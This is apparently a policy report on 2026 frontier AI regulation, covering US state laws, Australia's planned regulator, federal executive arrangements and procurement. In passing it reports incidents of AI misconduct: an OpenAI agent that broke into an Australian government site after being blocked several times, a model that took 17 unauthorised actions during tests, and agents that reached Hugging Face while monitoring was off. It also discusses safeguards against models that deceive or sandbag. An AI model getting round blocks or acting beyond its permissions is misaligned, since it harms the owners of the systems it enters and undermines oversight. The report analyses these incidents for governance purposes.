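- The company deployed the model, meaning that it gave third parties access for purposes other than developing or evaluating it.
- The filter was not in place.

The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone suffered harm or that the company meant to break its promise. The hardest thing to prove would probably be what the framework required. The company could argue that its tests did not show strong hacking ability, or that the framework's rule applied only to full releases and it had offered a limited preview.

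The company could also claim to have changed the framework. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the company might say that it dropped the filter requirement the day before launch and announce this three weeks later. A court would then have to decide whether the company can rely on a change that was unpublished at the time. The court should rule that it cannot, because otherwise a company could escape any promise by rewriting it privately.

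The penalty for breaking the framework is up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. If the company's launch report also claimed that the filter was working, the false statement could add up to another $1 million. The combined $2 million is about nine hours of the company's revenue. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so the attorney general might argue for a larger penalty, for instance by counting each product that used the model as a separate violation. The law does not provide for an order to withdraw the model.

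### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A similar dispute arose five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deployment.

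OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work through long tasks without human direction. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the intended meaning.

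It is unclear how a court would treat that ambiguity. American courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But they can also be reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain, and SB 53 doesn't specify which approach applies to frameworks.

The system card is a weak defence because OpenAI published it with the model, so outsiders could not learn beforehand how the company interpreted its promise. If the card changed the requirement, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

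Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, someone would need to check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that it did from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and an outside group cannot repeat that work.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office could therefore examine the complaint and drop it without the public finding out, so the lack of an announcement would not clear OpenAI. Still, the law allowed the Midas Project to allege a legal violation, whereas before 2026 it could have accused OpenAI only of breaking its word.

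### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the company's framework allowed. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent.

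The amended act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states. DLA Piper (2026) also found the three laws very similar, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. The table compares how they apply to large developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
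|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
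| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Distinctive feature | A plan for a public computing cluster | A new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Audits, and a ban on local AI rules |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, the law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, and Wilson Sonsini places the framework duty in the same second stage of the law. The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

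An audit like this would help with disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project could only infer from public documents which safeguards were running on the day of release, but an auditor could establish this by looking at the company's systems. The auditor would still have to decide what an ambiguous framework required, however, and the developer would be paying for the audit. The audit also checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

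In September 2026 California added two laws on outside checking, AB 1405 and SB 813. The 2025 version of AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Both measures would be useful for Illinois's audits, since anyone can currently claim to be a frontier AI auditor.

SB 813 began as a more controversial proposal. The 2025 version would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. SB 53 has no such safe harbour. The defence could encourage companies to accept stricter rules, but it could also leave an injured person without compensation because a certifier had been too lenient. The signed text may not include the original defence, so companies and their insurers need to check it.

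All these state laws are also vulnerable to a federal law that overrides them.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website for national health insurance statistics. The site had blocked the agent several times before the break-in, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. The agent could then reach non-public files and write data to an internal server. It does not appear to have taken personal information. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the agent was running on a prototype model in training.

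OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The company apologised for the breach and for its slow response. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* noted that it was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law.

SB 53 would probably not have helped. It does not require developers to warn the owner of a system that an agent has entered. The breach injured no one, so OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the agent had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. But minor incidents are often the best warning of serious ones, and a law that covers only injuries and catastrophes will miss most of them.

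The Australian government ordered a Rapid Review by its agencies, led by the prime minister's department, and accepted all 18 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that one recommendation was to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had already told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

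On 10 November the government published the recommendations, though not the full review, and announced that it would legislate. Frontier developers that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
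- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to do this. The question is reasonable, since the EU's AI Office has also had trouble with staffing.

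The plan would require companies to publish frameworks, as the American laws do, but it would also impose duties that the companies did not write. How much stricter this is in practice will depend on the bill, which the government expects to introduce in early 2027. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, what counts as a serious risk, how quickly a developer must report an incident or how large the penalties would be. If the law let each company decide which risks were serious, it could be much closer to SB 53 than the announcement suggests.

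The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if it created a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, where a company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures. A court would judge whether the developer's steps were reasonable, so a company that had promised very little in its framework could still be guilty. The government has agreed only to consider changes to the criminal law, so this offence is further off than the regulator.

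The parliamentary committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, around the end of November. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says the committee wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", the phrase Sam Altman had used. Developers that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This option matters because most frontier training takes place outside Australia, where an Australian regulator cannot easily inspect developers' offices.

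The committee also proposed barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it had to report about an incident, though they could investigate independently and penalise it on other evidence. A company is more likely to report a problem early if the report won't be used against it. But a regulator may learn of a violation from the company's own report and be unable to penalise it because no separate proof can be found. That seems acceptable for near misses, which outsiders would rarely hear about otherwise. It is harder to justify when a company has waited three months to report a break-in, so the protection should apply only to incidents reported by the deadline.

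### The incentive to promise less

One objection to the American design is that it penalizes companies for making clear promises. A developer that writes "we will not release this model without a filter" can break the law by doing so, while one that writes "we will consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to catch in a violation. A competent lawyer would recommend the second wording, so the law could gradually make frameworks vaguer and less useful to readers.

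California has taken a similar approach to privacy. Since 2004 it has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. The law set no minimum level of privacy, so a company could share its customers' data widely and still comply, as long as its policy disclosed this. In 2018 legislators decided that publication was not enough and passed another law giving consumers privacy rights, including the right to stop companies from selling their data.

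There is some evidence that safety frameworks have become weaker, but little evidence that SB 53 caused this. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but gave other reasons. OpenAI added its clause about competitors' releases in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Competition is probably the bigger cause so far.

The size of the penalties also weakens the objection. A company that would lose far more by delaying a model has little reason to rewrite its framework just to avoid a $1 million fine. But it may worry about publicity from a state lawsuit, or about injured people citing its broken promise in their own cases.

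Companies can also protect themselves by writing two documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both have compliance frameworks alongside their better-known safety policies. A company could put cautious language in its designated legal framework and more ambitious goals elsewhere. It would still have to avoid misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but a goal it calls aspirational is unlikely to be legally misleading. Outsiders therefore need to know which document the company considers binding under SB 53.

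Supporters of the design can reply that a company cannot weaken its framework unnoticed, because it has to publish material changes with a justification, and journalists, employees and customers can compare the versions. It also has to address all ten matters, so it cannot delete its section on weight security. These requirements do constrain developers, who before SB 53 could have withdrawn their frameworks altogether without breaking any law specifically about frontier AI.

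But publication works only if readers care and have some influence over the company. xAI received an F in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index and has continued to release models. The required topics set a minimum for what a company must discuss but put very few limits on what it does. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and would still comply with SB 53 as long as it followed its framework.

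Audits make broken promises easier to detect, which gives developers more reason to keep their promises but also more reason to make weaker ones. Once audits begin in Illinois in 2028, developers could therefore comply more closely with frameworks that require less of them.

The state can avoid this by setting a few requirements itself. It could start with rules that don't depend on knowing exactly how dangerous a model is, such as requiring companies to monitor agents during tests. It could also require a company to publish a weaker safeguard 30 days before relying on it, instead of up to 30 days afterwards, as SB 53 allows.

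## Voluntary arrangements with the US federal government

American states can penalise developers that break their published frameworks. Congress has passed no comparable law, so the federal government deals with frontier developers mainly by agreement. It tests some of their models before release, invites them to submit the most capable ones for a security review, and has a one-page accord with six companies on internal controls and audits. Courts cannot enforce any of these arrangements against a developer. But the government controls export licences and defence contracts, so companies may find it hard to refuse.

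### What a refusal could cost

Nobody can fine a developer for declining to show federal officials a model before release. But the Commerce Department could restrict the model's export, the Defense Department could buy from a rival, and the Federal Trade Commission, which already has an inquiry open into the industry, could demand more documents. Even without a threat from officials, the developer's lawyers can see these risks and will probably advise the company to cooperate.

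The federal government has already invoked two of these powers against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a legal and political fight between the Defense Department and Anthropic that began in February 2026. The administration has been trying in the federal courts to designate the company a "supply chain risk". In June, the Commerce Department also placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

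Some pressure of this kind is legitimate. Like any large customer, a government may prefer suppliers that let it test their products. Pressure becomes a problem when officials use a power that Congress granted for one purpose to win cooperation on another. A fair test is whether the government would have treated a fully cooperative company the same way, but outsiders can rarely tell because they don't see what officials and companies say to each other.

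### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the two companies agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release.

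This kind of access lets government testers use a model, but it need not include the weights, the training data or the company's internal records. CAISI can therefore measure how well a model hacks, but it would have had no obvious way to discover that OpenAI had left its monitoring off in July 2026.

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published results from their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models they tested. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

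The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. If CAISI publishes nothing about a model, the public cannot tell whether CAISI found no problems, found serious ones or never tested the model.

NIST has since announced broader testing. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that a new task force from several agencies will evaluate leading models before public release, and calls this a sharp reversal of the White House's earlier hands-off policy. A developer that declines to take part faces no stated penalty. Unlike the EU's AI Office, CAISI cannot demand access to a model.

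### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic's Mythos was the immediate cause of the reversal. In April 2026, a preview of the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models.

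Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was milder than its drafts. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned version would have made the government's review compulsory. A later version made the review voluntary but gave the government 90 days for it, which the White House then cut to 30 (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)).

Section 3 of the order, reproduced in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review should work:

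1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

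The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy put cybersecurity and national security ahead of broader AI safety. The order also gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and NIST is only one of the bodies they consult.

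The reduction from 90 days to 30 matters because developers now release models quickly. The median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to one tracker reported in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). A 30-day review fits into that gap, but with a 90-day review, a developer would often have its next model ready before the government had finished with the last one, and would have a strong reason to stop taking part. However, 30 days is short for measuring what a skilled attacker could do with a model, and the Congressional Research Service warned that it might not be long enough to identify the risks.

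### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. They presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

Public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, though one source said officials had not clearly defined the capabilities or the risk. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of officials will review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the developer's own employees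 may have only limited use of them.

That restriction on employees could be one of the framework's most valuable parts. It would reduce the danger from a model that the company is still using internally, although the reduction would last only as long as the review.

Models with downloadable weights appear to be outside the framework. This excludes the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry US officials most, though a voluntary American review seems unlikely to have covered them anyway. Smaller American developers complain that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and the makers of open models told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit theirs.

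Critics with little else in common objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, said that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, predicted an approach "more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. The consultant Michelle De Mooy raised similar concerns in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

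The administration has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the tests were public, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which abilities the government fears most. That does not justify hiding the procedure, because the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can object. Outsiders currently cannot judge whether the framework is specific or whether a company has followed it.

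### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Center for American Progress, this took them out of public use. Export controls normally restrict what a company sends abroad or shares with foreigners. Access to an online model is hard to limit to Americans, which may be why the controls ended domestic use as well.

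The controls did not block all foreign access to the models for long. Nolan reported that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July and that the model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off some of its safeguards, so the tests did not reflect the product customers would use. The result still supports the view that a government could reasonably worry about Mythos.

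OpenAI's next release came two weeks after the controls. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

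### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these events add up to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that no single step would be enough. Its case has five parts:

1. The government sets the standards that a frontier model must meet.
2. The government decides who gets a new model early.
3. The government decides when the public gets it.
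4. Companies cannot safely refuse, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic.
5. A government that does all this is licensing models, whatever it calls the system.

The claim about standards is the weakest. The order uses the benchmark to determine which models are covered, not which are safe enough to sell, and reports on the framework mention no pass mark for release. The order also has the company and the government choose trusted partners together. OpenAI shared its partners' names, but that does not prove officials could veto them.

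The claim about timing is much stronger. OpenAI changed its launch plan because the government asked, and waited 12 days for what the press described as permission. Customers are affected in much the same way whether a company calls that a request or a condition.

The main question is whether companies are free to refuse. The Center for American Progress reads the June export controls as punishment of Anthropic and an implicit threat to other companies. But the framework did not exist until August, so the controls cannot have been punishment for refusing to join it. The Commerce Department may have acted only because it thought the models were dangerous. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its suspicion rests largely on the administration's record of using federal power against opponents,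 including in the separate dispute over Anthropic's defence work. That record is a reason to demand an explanation for the controls, but it does not establish why the government imposed them.

The best reply to the argument as a whole is that the order does not create a licensing system. Under such a system, selling a product, such as a new medicine, is illegal until the government approves it, whereas a frontier developer may release a model unless the government finds a power to stop it. The Congressional Research Service likewise concluded that the order stops short of formal licensing. It also treated participation as optional, since it worried that major developers might decline to take part.

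The reply is legally correct, but it should reassure developers less than it seems to. A company that applies for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. As far as is publicly known, a developer under the current arrangement has none of these protections. Calling the arrangement "licensing" therefore overstates the government's formal control and makes the process sound more orderly than it is. The argument would be tested if a developer openly declined a review and released a covered model. If the developer faced no consequences, the arrangement would look voluntary.

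### The White House accord

The separate accord of 29 September 2026 is public, unlike the August framework. Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI signed it with Trump (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Meta and xAI are absent from the published lists of companies that backed the Paris declaration in November, so the accord covers more of the leading American developers than the declaration does. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the first White House promises in 2023, did not sign the accord.

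Most of the text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company promises four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
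- **An internal team.** Its staff check that all the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses the same things.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal and external reviewers and make sure the company acts on them.

The summer's incidents clearly influenced this list. A competent internal team of the kind the accord describes should have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was off before the agents reached Hugging Face. The external auditor also fills a gap in the 2023 promises, which did not specify who would check that they were kept.

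But the auditor assesses whether controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. The audit therefore checks whether the company follows its own policy, so a company with weak controls could pass.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". This may be the accord's most important promise, since shared standards would give auditors a better benchmark. However, the accord sets no date or procedure for this work and does not require the companies to publish the result. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that the accord also does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

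A sentence near the end of the document reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Another commits the companies to the controls whether or not anyone requires them. National Law Review considered the reference to codification the most interesting part of the document, because Congress could turn the four layers into duties and leave the technical details to companies and evaluators. Requirements about audits and boards might also stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. That is plausible, but "may make sense" does not oblige anyone to support a bill. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

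The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, how much the auditor may see, whether anyone will publish the results, or what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. Some of these gaps are natural in a one-page document. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Zuckerberg told reporters it was a start. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute considered it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered (Londoño 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

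### The December milestones

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It also asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

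On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and set the accord's first dates. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns. The wording differs between milestones in the report by CNA, which quotes parts of the White House's statement:

| Deadline | Milestone | Wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "agreed" (CNA's word) | The team's size and authority |
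| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed" (CNA's word) | Who qualifies, and when the first audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter | "agreed" (CNA's word) | When the controls must be running |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls | "committed" (White House) | Whether all six companies will use the same standards |
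| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee review compliance | "will aim" (White House) | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

In the passages that CNA quoted, the White House called the minimum standards a commitment and the board review an aim. It is harder to tell which of these the December milestones are. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House used "will aim" for the measures in general, which would make all of them aims. The difference is only in wording, since no one can penalise a company for missing any of them. But a dated promise is much easier to check than the September text. By New Year's Day, journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

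Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards, so the first contracts may define the auditor's work before anyone has decided what the auditor should measure. Board committees are meant to review compliance by the day the standards are due. At that point they can check whether the company has the right teams and documents in place, but they will have little evidence of whether the controls work.

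Hiring an auditor is also much less demanding than completing an audit. Faisal points out that the schedule sets no date for finishing an audit and doesn't define the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably meet the requirement with evaluators they already work with. xAI barely had a visible safety team in the summer, so it may have to make a real change to meet the December deadline.

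Faisal also reports that the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. That could help the companies agree on common standards. But neither Nvidia nor xAI was a member when the Forum wrote its report on thresholds, and talks inside an industry body will be no easier for the public to follow than the August briefing.

### Proposals for a federal statute

Several proposals would replace at least some of these arrangements with law. In early June 2026, OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which included a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The company argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of innovation. It added that the federal government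 has access to classified intelligence that no company can match.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a single national rulebook, especially one based on state laws it already has to follow, but the idea also has practical advantages. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough for Congress to combine them without much difficulty, and companies have already written documents to comply with them. However, Congress would also copy the state laws' main flaw, which is that they let each developer choose most of what its own framework requires.

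The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trahan's priorities are stricter than the accord. She wants the largest companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and stop silencing whistleblowers, and she wants both federal and state regulators to be able to enforce and update the rules (quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*).

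Trahan also co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. She told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Her argument is strongest for safety rules, which companies and the public need to read. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to judge whether a model could defeat the best cyber defences. A sensible law might therefore leave the secret tests with the NSA and give the decisions to the civilian agency, which would have to explain them.

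The Center for American Progress goes further in suggesting that Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. This would address much of its complaint about the export controls, because a president could still act quickly against a model like Mythos but would have to give reasons, which the developer could challenge.

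None of these proposals appeared to have become law by early December. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

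### The dispute over state law

Disagreement over pre-emption, or whether a federal law should override state laws, has been one of the main obstacles to a bill. Trump wants a single national approach. In December 2025 he signed an order to limit state regulation through lawsuits and funding cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). He said companies needed "a central source of approval" and could not go to California, New York and other states for it. Six months later, his order on frontier models ruled out using its review provisions to create any compulsory approval.

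An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The December order therefore created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states. It also required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information (Federal Register (2025)).

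That clause could be aimed at the publication duties in laws like SB 53. States can usually make companies disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The court found that the law probably compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. California could reply that a framework describes the company's own safety procedures, which is closer to a factual disclosure. The state seems to have the better argument on incident reports and weight security, and a less certain one on thresholds.

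Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. Senators from both parties have also opposed limiting state laws without federal rules to take their place, according to IAPP's *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain*.

The argument for a national law is reasonable, because a frontier developer sells the same model in every state and gains nothing from having 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. But these differences have done little harm so far, because the three state laws are so alike. If Congress overrode them and relied on the accord instead, a developer that ignored its own safety framework would no longer face even a $1 million penalty. A federal law could avoid this by first setting national minimum duties, then overriding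 only the state rules that cover the same duties.

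## What customers, insurers and courts require

An AI developer may lose a customer, an insurance policy or a lawsuit even if no regulator can fine it. Payment-card networks enforce their security standard through contracts, and AI buyers and insurers could in principle do the same. So far they have mostly protected themselves, and very little of what they ask for concerns catastrophic risk.

### What large buyers ask for

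A bank that wants to build on a developer's model normally sends a security questionnaire and a draft contract. It may ask for a SOC 2 report or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001. The contract typically covers whether the developer may train on the bank's data, how soon it must report a breach, and who pays if the model's output infringes a copyright.

These demands can spread a practice without a law. Anthropic was not obliged to get its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and it most likely did so to satisfy business customers. But a breach clause usually covers only the customer's own data, so it would not have required OpenAI to tell a bank that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Harm from a stolen model or an escaped agent falls mainly on people outside the contract, and a purchasing department has little reason to bargain on their behalf. A buyer could ask to see the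 external auditor's conclusions, or for the right to end the contract if the developer breaks its own safety framework, but only a very large customer could insist, because there are few frontier models to choose from.

The US government sets conditions on the AI it buys. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, under which contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and must make it practical to change suppliers. A second memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI", requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must also obtain the supplier's acceptable-use policy, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model card, system card or similar document.

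That last item makes part of a 2023 voluntary commitment a condition of sale. But neither memorandum limits dangerous capabilities, and both exempt national security systems. If the Pentagon finishes the security framework that Congress ordered for defence AI, it could go much further.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer can also demand fewer restrictions. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations broke down, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, four days after announcing the decision. The designation lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its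 own work and its contractors' work.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts. In California, a federal judge ruled for the company on 27 August. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, and that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the retaliation was for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy.

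The D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The decision rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without being hostile, and excused the department's failure to follow the act's procedures as a harmless error.

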